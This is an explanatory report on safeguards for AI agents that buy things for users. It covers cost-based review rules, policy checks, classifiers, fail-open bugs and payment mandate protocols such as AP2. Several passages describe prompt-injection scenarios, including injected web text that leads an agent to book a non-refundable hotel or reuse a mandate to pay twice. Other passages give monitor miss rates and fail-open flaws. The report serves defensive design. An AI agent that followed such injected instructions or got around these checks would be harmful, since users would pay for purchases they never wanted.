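- *B* is the value of a good purchase.

The layer picks the option with the lowest expected cost, measured against an ideal outcome in which good purchases go through and wrong ones don't. Allowing the action costs *pL*, the probability that it is wrong times the user's loss if it is. Asking a person costs *r* + (1 − *d*)*pL*, the reviewer's time plus the expected loss from errors the reviewer misses. Refusing costs (1 − *p*)*B*, the expected value of the good purchases it blocks.

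In the table, *r* is $1, *d* is 0.8 and *B* is $60. The first case could be a refundable room with a $12 cancellation fee, and the second could be the non-refundable hotel. In the third case, suspicious text on a web page may have led the agent to choose the same hotel.

| *p* | *L* | Cost of allowing | Cost of review | Cost of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12 | $0.24 | $1.05 | $58.80 | Allow |
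| 2% | $410 | $8.20 | $2.64 | $58.80 | Review |
| 60% | $410 | $246.00 | $50.20 | $24.00 | Refuse |

Review is cheaper than allowing when *dpL* is greater than *r*, which here means an expected loss above $1.25. For the $410 hotel, review becomes cheaper than allowing once the chance of error exceeds about 0.3%, and refusal becomes cheaper than review at about 42%. Any estimate of *p* between those two figures leads to review, so a rough estimate is enough in the second case.

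The idea is much older than AI agents. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies a version of it to robots that must choose whether to carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and traces it to earlier work on classifiers that can decline to answer. On household instructions, Derner's method had an average penalty of 0.28 per decision on an arbitrary scale, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches. One of those approaches was a prompt that told the model the penalty for each error, which worked less well than using the penalties in a calculation.

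The chance of error, *p*, is probably the hardest input to estimate. Derner asked a model about each instruction ten times and counted the answers, but all ten often agreed, so the count was a poor guide to how likely they were to be right. For two of the six model setups, a gate that relied only on this vote never carried out a clear instruction. Combining the vote with separate scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk fixed the problem, but took eleven model outputs per decision instead of one.

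The other inputs are uncertain too:

- **Loss.** The hotel's price puts a figure on *L*, but a leaked passport number has no obvious price, and the harm may come years later.
- **Review cost.** A review takes the user's attention and may delay the purchase until the room is gone. In a robot example from *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), raising the cost of a question from 1 to 6 changes the rule from asking whenever the robot is less than 82% likely to be right to asking only below 24%.
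- **Errors caught.** People who see too many requests may approve them without reading. Review of the $410 hotel is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than about 12% of errors. In the third case, review would be cheaper than refusal only if the reviewer caught more than about 91%.
- **Value of the purchase.** The layer knows the price of the room but not how much the family wants it. If *B* were above about $125 in the third case, review would be the better choice.

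The rule also doesn't account for reviewers rejecting good purchases, and it treats each action separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a conceptual model in which unreviewed errors lead to further errors. In its example, 78% of actions go unreviewed when the expected harm per action is a third of the review cost, but only 8% do when the harm is 80% of that cost. If errors did not spread, reviewing nothing would be cheapest in both cases. Booking a trip is partly like this, since a flight on the wrong date leads to a hotel on the wrong date.

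### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

A deterministic check applies written rules in code and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. It works well for amounts, merchants and recipients. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026), who works for the company behind the check, tested one on 4,371 attacks that people had written during a public contest to steal money from a simulated bank's payment agent. At the three policy levels that permitted payments only to approved recipients, 14 models sent money to someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it.

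The check allowed 25,370 payments, so it did not achieve this by refusing everything. But it tested whether the policy permitted the recipient, amount and other details, so a payment could pass even if the user didn't want it. The 140 failures are also a poor guide to how often a typical attack works, because two of the 790 attack sessions produced about half of them.

A fixed rule also needs the relevant facts. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of formally verified rules, blocks any call whose effect it cannot determine, such as a market order with no price. Under the user's instructions, a hotel booking with no cancellation terms should at least go to review, because its effect cannot be determined either.

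A language model can read cancellation terms or judge whether a purchase fits a vague request, but its judgement can be unstable. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten models would act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse in 156 scenarios, including purchases. On 48 of the scenarios, equivalent wordings of the question changed how often a model chose to act by 4.2 to 52.5 percentage points, depending on the model. When Pochampally wrote out the rule that settled each case, the three models tested were right at least 97% of the time. Models also asked less often when they had to do the task themselves. One chose to ask in 47.5% of cases when judging a proposed action but in 4.2% when acting with tools, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the agent.

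Anthropic has moved further towards model judgement in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users who kept clicking "approve" stopped paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier in auto mode reviews each tool call and blocks risky ones, and the user gets a prompt if the agent keeps trying blocked actions. Auto mode is now the default on several plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

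gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's test results, reports that the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Its first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% and missed 6.6%, so the second stage greatly reduced interruptions but let more bad actions through. These were coding tasks, and 52 is a small sample, but a miss rate anywhere near 17% would be too high for non-refundable purchases without a spending limit as well.

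The two methods can work together. Sapien's policies can include a narrow yes-or-no question for a model, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, but a "yes" cannot permit anything the rest of the policy forbids. For the hotel, a model could check whether the terms amount to "non-refundable", and code could then enforce the budget and send the booking to review. If an attacker fooled the model about the terms, the code would still enforce the budget.

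### When the layer is unavailable

The layer can crash, time out or receive an answer it can't read. It fails closed if it then blocks the action, and fails open if it lets the action through. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) recommends recording such an action as "unevaluated", since counting it as compliant would make the layer look more reliable than it is.

Software can fail open without its developers noticing. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 open-source agent systems and found fail-open handling in 30 of them, although only 23 of the 146 instances were exploitable. One was an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, which asked a model whether a tool call complied with a policy. If the reply was empty or unreadable, or the request failed, the program treated the tool call as allowed. Two later checks would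 have blocked the tool call after an error, but the program had already converted the error into an ordinary approval.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens prompts to coding agents for confidential data, fails closed after a ten-second timeout or any other error. The paper argues that leaked data can't be recovered, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. The same argument applies to the passport message. But failing closed can stop a lot of legitimate work. In *Governed MCP* (2026), which uses a model to check every tool call, a failure of that model blocks all tool calls on the system until the model recovers. Failing closed also doesn't help when a model runs normally but gives a confident wrong answer.

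*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes blocking high-risk actions when a check takes too long, but allowing lower-risk ones if the system logs them and alerts someone. On the family's trip, the fare search could continue during an outage, while the hotel booking and passport message would wait. The refundable tickets are a closer call. The family could cancel them and might lose the fare by waiting, but letting them through would give an attacker a reason to overload the layer. A low spending limit that works without the layer, such as one on the payment token, would be a sensible condition for allowing the purchase.

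## How can a merchant or bank check what the user authorised?

When the user approves the $410 hotel booking, the enforcement layer's operator has a record of the approval, but the hotel and the user's bank see only an ordinary card payment. Even the limits on a payment token, such as the allowance in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, do not prove that the user agreed to them.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates to provide that proof. The version Google announced in September 2025 had three kinds of mandate, and many pages still describe that version, including its Intent Mandate for purchases made while the user is away. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has two kinds and appears to be the latest. Its number marks it as a pre-release, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its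 work on passkeys, will develop AP2 further in a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

Evidence from real purchases is scarce. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed the security of version 0.2 and built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment.

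### Two mandates, each open or closed

The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card. The agent shows it to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other service that holds the user's card details and releases a payment token. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular purchase.

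| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | Acceptable items and merchants | One finished booking |
| Payment Mandate | Limits on amount, payee, card and timing | One amount for that booking |

Both mandates depend on digital signatures and hashes. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a given signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if someone has altered the signed text. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and it changes if even one character of the document changes.

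### A purchase with the user present

Suppose the user is holding the phone when the agent finds the $410 room. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase has these steps:

1. The hotel creates a checkout, a record of the room and its price, and signs it.
2. The agent gets a list of available cards from the credential provider, chooses one, and drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate.
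3. The trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, shows the drafts to the user. The user consents, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel, which compares the mandate with the booking and starts the payment.
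6. The hotel's payment service provider checks that the token is for this booking and processes the charge.
7. The hotel issues a signed Checkout Receipt and the payment service provider issues a signed Payment Receipt. Each contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

The trusted surface could be a bank's app, a browser, or a part of the agent developer's own app that contains no AI. It is separate from the agent because AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. The separation prevents a manipulated agent from signing a mandate as the user, though the agent can still draft a bad one.

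The hash of the hotel's signed checkout appears in both closed mandates and ties the payment to the booking. If a thief attached the Payment Mandate to a different $410 room, the hashes would not match. The hash also protects privacy, because the credential provider receives it instead of the booking details. The hotel must use a signature method that includes randomness. Otherwise, a company with the hotel's price list could hash every possible booking and find the one that matches.

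The signature may come from the user's key or from the key of the company that provides the agent. In the first arrangement, an outside issuer that merchants trust, such as a bank, gives the user a digital credential. In the second, the company signs with its own key after the user consents on its screen, so the hotel has the company's word that the user agreed. That may be enough to detect a thief, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute about whether the company's screen showed the right terms.

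### A purchase with the user absent

Suppose the user wants the agent to watch hotel prices overnight. According to AP2's overview, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy. It then drafts open mandates, and the user approves them on the trusted surface before going to bed.

Each open mandate contains the user's constraints and the agent's public key. The agent holds the matching secret key, so a thief who copied the mandate could not use it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

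When the agent finds a room, the hotel signs a checkout as before. The agent drafts closed mandates, signs them with its own key, and sends them with the open ones. Each closed mandate contains a hash of its open mandate, which stops anyone from pairing it with a more generous open mandate. The hotel and the credential provider can trace the purchase from the agent's signature back to the user's approval and check it against the constraints.

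The agent shows each party only the parts of an open mandate which that party needs. If the user permitted ten hotels, the hotel that gets the booking sees only its own name.

A merchant that cannot tell whether a purchase meets the constraints can return an error called `unresolved_constraint`. This can bring the user back to approve the closed mandates directly, as in the first flow. AP2 notes that an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose when the user is present. Mandates are therefore probably most useful when the user is away.

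### What each party must check

Version 0.2 requires the following checks. They must run in deterministic code, even if the merchant uses a language model to talk to the agent.

| Party | Required checks |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The signatures on the Checkout Mandate are valid; its hash matches the checkout; the booking meets every constraint in any open Checkout Mandate |
| Credential provider, and the card network if involved | The signatures on the Payment Mandate are valid; the payment meets every constraint in any open Payment Mandate |
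| Payment service provider | The payment token is limited to this checkout |

A party that does not recognise a constraint's type must treat the constraint as failed. A merchant or bank can delegate its checks to another company. For example, a small hotel could leave them to its payment service provider, and an enforcement layer's operator could offer the same service.

The table does not include the issuer. The issuer may receive the Payment Mandate, but, as Aviv and colleagues point out, AP2 doesn't define or change how issuers process payments. A bank has a defined role in checking only if it also acts as the credential provider. Even then, it sees the amount, the hotel's name, the card and a hash, but not the cancellation terms. The Payment Mandate's optional `risk_data` field, which is for risk signals from the trusted surface, could hold a tag such as "non-refundable". But the specification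 does not define the field's contents, so the bank would need to agree on a format with whoever fills it in.

A company that fills several roles must carry out the checks for all of them. PayPal, for example, says its wallet handles credentials and consent, while its other systems route payments to issuers and networks.

### The trip as constraints

The table compares the user's two instructions for the family trip, and some other wishes a family might have, with the constraints in version 0.2.

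| Wish | AP2 constraint | Can code check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $2,000 in total | `payment.budget` with `payment.agent_recurrence` | Yes, if someone keeps a running total |
| Spend at most $700 on any booking | `payment.amount_range` | Yes |
| Use only these airlines and hotels | `checkout.allowed_merchants` and `payment.allowed_payees` | Yes |
| Pay with the family's travel card | `payment.allowed_payment_instruments` | Yes |
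| Buy four seats on one of these two flights | `checkout.line_items` | Yes, if the mandate lists their item numbers |
| Travel on the second weekend of July | None | Only if the item number identifies the date |
| Ask before buying anything non-refundable | None | No |
| Send passport details only to the airline | None, since no payment takes place | No |
| Choose a hotel the children will like | None | No |

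There is a date constraint, `payment.execution_date`, but it limits when the payment happens and not when the family travels.

The non-refundable hotel can satisfy all these constraints. It costs less than $700, fits the total budget, and could be on the list of permitted hotels. The hotel's signed checkout may state its refund terms. One sample checkout in AP2's documentation includes the words "30-day returns", but no constraint in version 0.2 checks that field.

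The user has some ways around this. If the hotel gives refundable and non-refundable rates different item numbers, the mandate can list only the refundable ones, although the agent has to know those numbers before the user signs. The user could also sign an open mandate for flights but not for hotels. The agent would then have to ask the user to approve every room, including refundable ones.

A third option is to write a new constraint, which AP2 permits. Its author must give it a unique name, a data format and an exact method of evaluation. A hotel that does not support the constraint must treat it as failed, and can return `unresolved_constraint` to bring the user back in. That suits this instruction, because the user wanted to be asked. But until hotels adopted the constraint, the user would be asked about refundable rooms too.

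The $2,000 limit is also hard to express. Each open Payment Mandate must refer to an open Checkout Mandate, and the constraint that lists permitted items cannot be split across several checkouts. If the airline and the hotel are separate merchants, the family may need two pairs of mandates, and each budget counts only its own payments. The family could allot $1,200 to flights and $800 to the hotel. If the tickets then cost $640, the agent could not put the remaining $560 towards a better room. A single Checkout Mandate that named only the permitted merchants might cover both bookings, but it would not control what the agent bought from them.

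Someone also has to keep a running total of spending. EMVCo (2026), which maintains technical standards for card payments, has proposed a shared record of what the user authorised, including cumulative budgets. Merchants, issuers and others could consult it before, during and after a purchase. The proposal is a draft, and nobody has to use it yet, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*.

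The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit in `payment.amount_range` as a whole number of cents, but its example shows 100.50. The example for `payment.budget` appears to be in dollars, while the payments that count towards it are in cents. If one company's software writes a $2,000 limit as 200000 cents and another's reads the number as dollars, the family's limit becomes $200,000.

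### Using one open mandate twice

Suppose the user signs an open mandate for one room at up to $500, and the agent then reads a page with an injected instruction. The agent could sign two closed mandates and book rooms at two hotels. Each hotel would receive valid signatures and a price within the limit, and neither would know about the other booking, so the user would pay for both rooms.

AP2 therefore forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it receives a signed receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected. If the first hotel accepts the booking, the agent has to stop. If no receipt arrives, it has to wait, because it can't tell whether the booking went through. It might lose a second room while waiting, but that is usually better than paying for both.

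This rule's weakness is that it binds the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. The documentation therefore assigns the job to ordinary code in the agent's software, which can check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. The model must not be able to alter the receipts. The developer may delegate this work to another company, so an enforcement layer could do it. Credential providers, networks and payment service providers may also reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. A credential provider that handled both hotel payments would be well placed to notice the second one, so making this check compulsory seems worthwhile.

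Some reuse is legitimate, as with a monthly grocery order. The `payment.agent_recurrence` constraint permits it, although the general rule against reuse mentions no exception. Aviv and colleagues read the two together as allowing reuse only while the recurrence and budget constraints permit it. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examined reuse in the first version of AP2, and Aviv and colleagues write that version 0.2 fixes some of the earlier problems.

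### What the specification leaves out

A travel agent program might pass the hotel search to a specialist hotel agent. The user's open mandate contains only the first agent's key, so the second agent cannot sign the booking. AP2 describes passing a mandate between agents as possible in principle, but puts it outside the scope of version 0.2. For now, the first agent would have to sign for the specialist's choice, even if it had no independent way to judge that choice.

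The specification only partly covers disputes. It explains how to check the evidence by recomputing the checkout's hash, verifying both mandates, and confirming that each receipt matches its mandate. It does not explain who decides the dispute, how long each company must keep its records, or how one company requests them from another. A bank that holds the Payment Mandate for the $410 room would need the Checkout Mandate to see the refund terms, and would have to ask the hotel or the agent's provider for it. The specification says an automatic way to retrieve it would be very useful, but does not include one.

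AP2 also does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. The protocol starts from the draft mandate, so if the agent has misunderstood the request, the user has to notice the error on the trusted surface.

### Mastercard's record of intent

*Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a related format that Mastercard developed with Google, is at draft version 0.1 and links up to three signed layers. First, a credential provider gives the user a credential that lasts about a year. The user then signs either a final purchase, valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of constraints, valid for 24 hours to 30 days. If the user chose constraints, the agent signs the final payment and checkout details in a third layer, which lasts about five minutes.

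The most important difference from AP2 is that Mastercard's chain always begins with the credential provider, whereas AP2 lets the agent's provider vouch for the user's consent. A merchant therefore does not have to rely on the agent's provider for proof that the user agreed. The last layer also expires quickly, which limits how long a stolen record is useful.

In Mastercard's technical description of the format, software can enforce the amount, payee and merchant, but a product's brand, colour and size are only informational, and resolving disputes is out of scope. If a user asks for blue shoes under $100 and the agent buys red ones for $90, the colour would not stop the payment, though the record may help to show the mistake afterwards. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), by Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes the format more broadly, as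 capturing the consumer's specific instructions and giving all parties a clear audit trail for disputes.

### Authorised, delivered and wrong

ChatGPT Wallet currently asks the user to approve every purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, argues that this safeguard will not and should not last, because an agent that needs approval every time is only a faster way to check out. Wagman expects users to approve the instruction they give the agent instead of each purchase, and argues that permission to spend can't then substitute for permission to use its own judgment.

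Wagman's example is a family vacation with a $5,000 budget. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the trip is not the one the family wanted.

A mandate can show that these purchases were within the budget. According to Wagman, it cannot show that the agent understood the family's preferences, acted in their interest or was free of outside incentives. An analysis by Aviv and colleagues supports part of this. They identified 48 threats to version 0.2, rated eight as high-risk in at least one setup, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their test system. They conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what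 the user wanted, because an attacker can manipulate the information the agent uses before anyone signs. For example, a false hotel listing could lead the agent to draft a mandate that only the attacker's hotel satisfies. The demonstrations show that such attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed against a commercial product.

### How far would richer mandates help?

One reply is to put more of the user's wishes into the mandate. Wagman proposes including priorities, acceptable trade-offs, and conditions for asking the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". A draft posted with the IETF, an internet standards body, would extend Mastercard's format with conditions about the circumstances of a purchase, such as whether a venue is open.

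In Wagman's example, the missing bags are the easiest to catch. If the airline sells bags as separate items, AP2's existing `checkout.line_items` constraint is enough, because a booking for four seats does not satisfy a mandate for four seats and four bags. If the bags are part of the fare, the constraint works only if the airline uses a different item number for a fare without them. The airline also has a conflict of interest, because it must check the Checkout Mandate and its own agent removed the bags. If it skipped the check, someone could find the mismatch in the records later, but the family would already have paid. Code on the agent's side should therefore run the same check before the agent signs.

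To catch a flight booked for the wrong weekend, the mandate needs a new constraint on travel dates, which would be simple to write and check. This would work if the agent understood the dates but booked the wrong flight. But if the agent misread the request and wrote the wrong dates into the mandate, and the user signed it without noticing, those dates would pass every later check.

The hotel requirement is harder to turn into a rule. "Close to the beach" could become "within ten minutes", but the parties would need to agree on whether that means walking or driving, which beach counts, and whose map to use. Asking the user is probably better. Code can apply a rule that sends any hotel without a verified travel time back to the user, but not "Ask me if anything seems wrong", which depends on the judgement of the same agent that thought the hotel was fine.

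More detailed mandates could therefore have prevented most of what went wrong on this trip, but only if the family had thought of each problem in advance. That is a lot to ask, because a user who has specified the dates, bags, travel times and refund terms has already done much of the planning that the agent was supposed to do. Each added condition can also rule out a good trip or require the agent to ask the user another question. The extra questions seem worth it for expensive or irreversible purchases, such as non-refundable flights, but may not be for a weekly grocery order.

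An agent could satisfy every condition and still choose badly. Suppose two hotels meet the family's requirements, and the agent picks the worse one because its owner pays the agent's platform for bookings. The merchant and the bank would find nothing wrong with the mandate. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but that business models change. Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty, like those that govern brokers and financial advisers, which would require the platform to disclose paid influence and meet enforceable standards for serving the user's interests. Checking compliance would require knowing which hotels the agent considered and why it ranked them as it did, and neither AP2 mandate has a field for that information.

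## What must agent developers build and supply?

Budgets, risk tags and mandates help only if they reach the software that makes the decision, and most of the information in them comes from the agent developer. What the developer has to build depends on where the check takes place.

### Four places to stop the hotel booking

| Place | What it sees | What can bypass it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
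| Agent's own software | The user's request, the pages the agent read and every proposed call | Any code in the agent that runs a tool without calling the check | Agent developer |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Each tool call, plus whatever context the developer sends with it | Shell commands, and web requests that take another route | Developer, deploying business or outside operator |
| Wallet that releases a payment token | Amount, merchant, checkout and risk signals | A card number the agent already has, or any action without a payment | Wallet or payment provider |
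| Card network or merchant | The network sees the charge and the token; the merchant sees the order and its own refund terms | For the network, payments that don't use cards; for the merchant, a purchase from another shop | Card network or merchant |

A check inside the agent's software can compare the hotel's refund terms with the user's exact words. But the hotel and the bank have only the developer's word that the check ran.

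A gateway's operator can use an existing policy engine to make the gateway's decisions. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes Open Policy Agent, which takes structured data about a request, applies rules written in a language called Rego, and returns a structured answer. For the hotel, the gateway could send it the price, the refund terms and the user's limits, and get back "review" with a reason. Cedar, a similar system, refuses any request that no rule permits. It answers only allow or deny, so the operator would have to build the review step separately. Neither engine blocks calls itself, so the gateway has to hold the call until the answer arrives. The developer also has to send the refund terms, or a rule about non-refundable rooms can't work.

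Adyen, the payment provider, does the wallet's job for agents that use the Agentic Commerce Protocol. According to Adyen's *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow*, it issues the payment token, with the merchant and amount limits in the allowance, unless the action in the risk signal is `blocked` or `manual_review`. A developer who wants the user to review the hotel therefore has to wait for the user's answer before sending the request.

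Those limits protect the user only if the model cannot set them. If a hijacked agent could fill in the allowance, it might request a token for the attacker's shop. The developer should therefore use ordinary code to copy the merchant and amount from the checkout the user approved, and should keep the card number away from the model.

Card networks and banks can stop a payment without any help from the agent, but they may also stop legitimate ones. Many online card payments go through 3-D Secure, a system in which the user's bank checks up to 150 pieces of data about the purchase and may ask for a one-time code. An agent often runs in a data centre and doesn't type or touch a screen, so its traffic looks suspicious. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, the bank then asks for a code that the agent cannot receive, and the purchase times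 out. The article also notes that card-network controls do not apply when an agent pays with a stablecoin through x402.

For the family's trip, the rules about non-refundable rooms and passport details belong inside the agent or at the gateway, which have the facts needed to apply them. A cap on the payment token is a good backup because it limits the loss even if the agent gets around the gateway.

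### What the developer has to send

Wherever the check takes place, it depends on six things from the developer.

| Item | For the hotel booking |
|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | What the booking tool does, which arguments it takes, and that it can commit the user to a payment |
| Agent identity | A registered name and a public key |
| Signed requests | Proof that a request came from this agent and that nobody altered it |
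| The user's instruction | The $2,000 limit and "ask before buying anything non-refundable", with limits that code can check |
| Logs | The proposed booking, the terms on offer, the decision, who approved it and what the hotel charged |
| Handling of refusals and reviews | A way to wait, explain the delay, and try again without paying twice |

Tool annotations cover only a small part of the first item, because they omit prices and refund terms. The user's instruction is harder to supply, since people leave a lot unsaid. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, recommends that developers specify how much discretion the agent has over anything the user didn't mention. It also recommends keeping a record of what the user reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, because a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough.

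The developer may also have to show the user the merchant's terms. *Building Responsible AI Agents* (Melcher, Culp and Harned) suggests that an agent pause so that the user can read and accept a site's terms, or at least log the terms and present them afterwards. In the hotel example, only the pause would help, because the user would see the log after the agent had spent the $410.

Developers must do more to handle a pending review than a refusal. According to Visa's developer documentation, a bank may verify the user by sending them to its own app or calling them. The agent must then wait for a notification from Visa, tell the user that it is waiting, and keep a record that links the notification to the right attempt. If the user's device fails to set up a passkey (a sign-in credential that the user unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN), the developer must tell the user instead of silently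 retrying.

Developers also need to ensure that agents retry a request only when it is safe. Suppose an agent requests a token for the hotel and the connection drops before the answer arrives. Adyen lets the platform attach a unique value, called an idempotency key, to each request. If the platform resends the request with the same key, Adyen returns the original token, or an error if the details have changed. This prevents a second token but not a second booking, so the developer needs similar protection on the call that reserves the room.

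### Binding an approval to the exact action

After the user approves a booking, the hotel can add a fee, or an injected instruction can lead the agent to change the dates. If the layer recorded only "hotel approved", the approval would appear to cover the changed booking too.

EBL-Core, which Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, is a set of requirements for preventing this. Wu and Zhang work for Havenlon, a security company. Applied to the hotel, the process would go like this:

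1. The agent fills in every detail of the booking, and software puts it into a standard form, so that two copies of the same booking are always identical.
2. The layer compares the booking with the user's recorded intent and with two sets of rules. The root policy contains the basic rules. The operational policy can add restrictions but cannot weaken the root policy.
3. The layer checks the evidence that the rules call for, which might be the refund terms and the user's approval. Missing, expired, conflicting or unknown evidence cannot support a decision to allow.
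4. If the layer allows the booking, it creates a record that identifies the exact booking, the rules, the evidence and the time limits. This record does not itself give anyone the power to book.
5. After verifying the record, the layer issues an execution grant, which permits this one booking.
6. The layer checks the grant again when the agent uses it. A successful use changes its status from "issued" to "consumed", and nobody can use it again. The grant can also expire, or someone can revoke it.

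If the price or the dates change, the booking no longer matches the grant, and the layer has to refuse it or decide again. AP2's closed mandates give similar protection to payments. An execution grant can also cover an action that involves no payment. For example, a grant to send passport details to the airline would not permit sending them to another address.

Strict matching could produce many extra questions for the user, for example when an exchange rate moves the price by a few cents. To address this, EBL-Core lets the recorded intent specify which details may vary. If the user agreed to pay up to $420, the layer could issue a new grant for $412 without asking again. The developer has to offer that range before the user approves, and a wide range lets a manipulated agent change more without asking the user.

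Wu and colleagues tested a small version of the system for financial transfers. It gave the specified result in all 34 fixed test cases and in 15 checks of altered requests and grant handling. They also ran 100 trials in which 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once, and exactly one succeeded each time. An agent that retries a booking several times needs this property. But the test kept its grants in the memory of a single program, and the property would be harder to guarantee in a commercial layer that runs on many servers.

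The grant also depends on the rest of the system. Wu and colleagues state that EBL-Core does not establish that the recorded intent is what the user meant, that the evidence is true, or that the agent has no other way to act. For example, an agent with a saved card number could still book the hotel through an ordinary web page without a grant.

### How a site recognises an agent

A hotel's website can't distinguish an unidentified agent from any other program filling in a form, so its bot detection may block the agent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* predicts that merchants will block agents if there is no accepted way to prove that a purchase was authorised, because merchants may have to absorb the chargebacks.

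Web Bot Auth, from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, uses signed web requests to identify agents. According to AlgeriaTech, it uses RFC 9421, an internet standard for signing web messages. The developer publishes a public key, and the agent's software signs parts of each request, such as the site's address and an expiry time. A copied signature fails on another site or after it expires, so the hotel can tell which developer's software sent the request.

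Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds information about the shopper and the payment. Visa developed it with Cloudflare and launched it in October 2025, partly because bot detection was blocking legitimate purchases. FBT Gibbons describes three parts:

- An agent recognition signature shows that the card network has approved the agent.
- A consumer identity object links the agent to a customer profile that the merchant may already have.
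- A payment container signature covers a hash of the payment details, so the merchant can detect a change.

The agent also tells the merchant what it intends to do, Visa's Rubail Birwadker said in VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. A hotel could use this to let a buying agent check out while limiting programs that only collect prices.

A valid signature proves who sent the request, but the hotel still doesn't know whether the user agreed to lose $410 if the trip is cancelled. If a registered agent follows an injected instruction, its requests still have valid signatures. FBT Gibbons writes that the Trusted Agent Protocol also rejects spending beyond the user's limits, but the non-refundable room is within the budget. A missing signature proves little too, because a small developer may have built a legitimate agent and never registered it.

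### Visa's rules for agent providers

Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026). Visa's rulebook formally governs the banks and other financial institutions in its system, and the public edition omits some security details. FBT Gibbons reports that the rules now require agent transactions to use a Visa-issued token and to verify identity as specified by Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for agent payments. The programme's documentation is therefore the best public guide to what developers must do.

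The table sets the four duties that Goodwin lists beside the relevant parts of that documentation.

| Duty | What developers do in Visa Intelligent Commerce |
|---|---|
| Register with the network | Join the Visa Agent Registry Service, which Visa uses to validate the agent's signatures |
| Authenticate the user's instruction | Have the user approve it with a passkey tied to their device |
| Enforce controls that match what the user delegated | Send Visa the purchase instruction before requesting payment credentials for it |
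| Keep records | Store the token's identifier, and log extra verification that takes place outside the agent |

The developer must first obtain a token for the user's card and enrol it. The user then gives an instruction, and the agent receives payment credentials only after the user authenticates that instruction. According to Visa, the agent can submit those credentials through a merchant's API or by filling in the guest checkout. Without a Trusted Agent Protocol signature, a hotel that receives them through its guest checkout might not know that an agent is buying.

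Visa's rules clearly define the developer's role in the transaction, but consumer law often does not. Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) observes that most legal duties still assume the shopper deals directly with the merchant. If the family never sees the hotel's page, someone else has to show them the cancellation terms, and the developer is the obvious candidate.

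Card networks also lack a category for these purchases. They divide payments into those the cardholder starts and is present to authenticate, and those a merchant starts later under an earlier agreement. A hotel booking that an agent makes overnight fits neither type, FBT Gibbons explains, because the user is asleep and has never dealt with that hotel. Adyen tells merchants to submit payments made with its agent tokens as unscheduled charges to a stored card. Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them. Mastercard instead handles agent payments through programmes such as Agent Pay.

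Visa also runs a testing programme called Agentic Ready, which began with the banks that issue cards. Visa says these banks test card enrolment, token creation, authentication and payment authorisation, among other things, using live cards and real merchants. Banks can also try out spending limits for agents, and Banco Santander has completed a full purchase with a card credential issued in Spain, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments*. On 2 July 2026 Visa (2026) announced live agent purchases at participating European merchants, after earlier tests at controlled storefronts.

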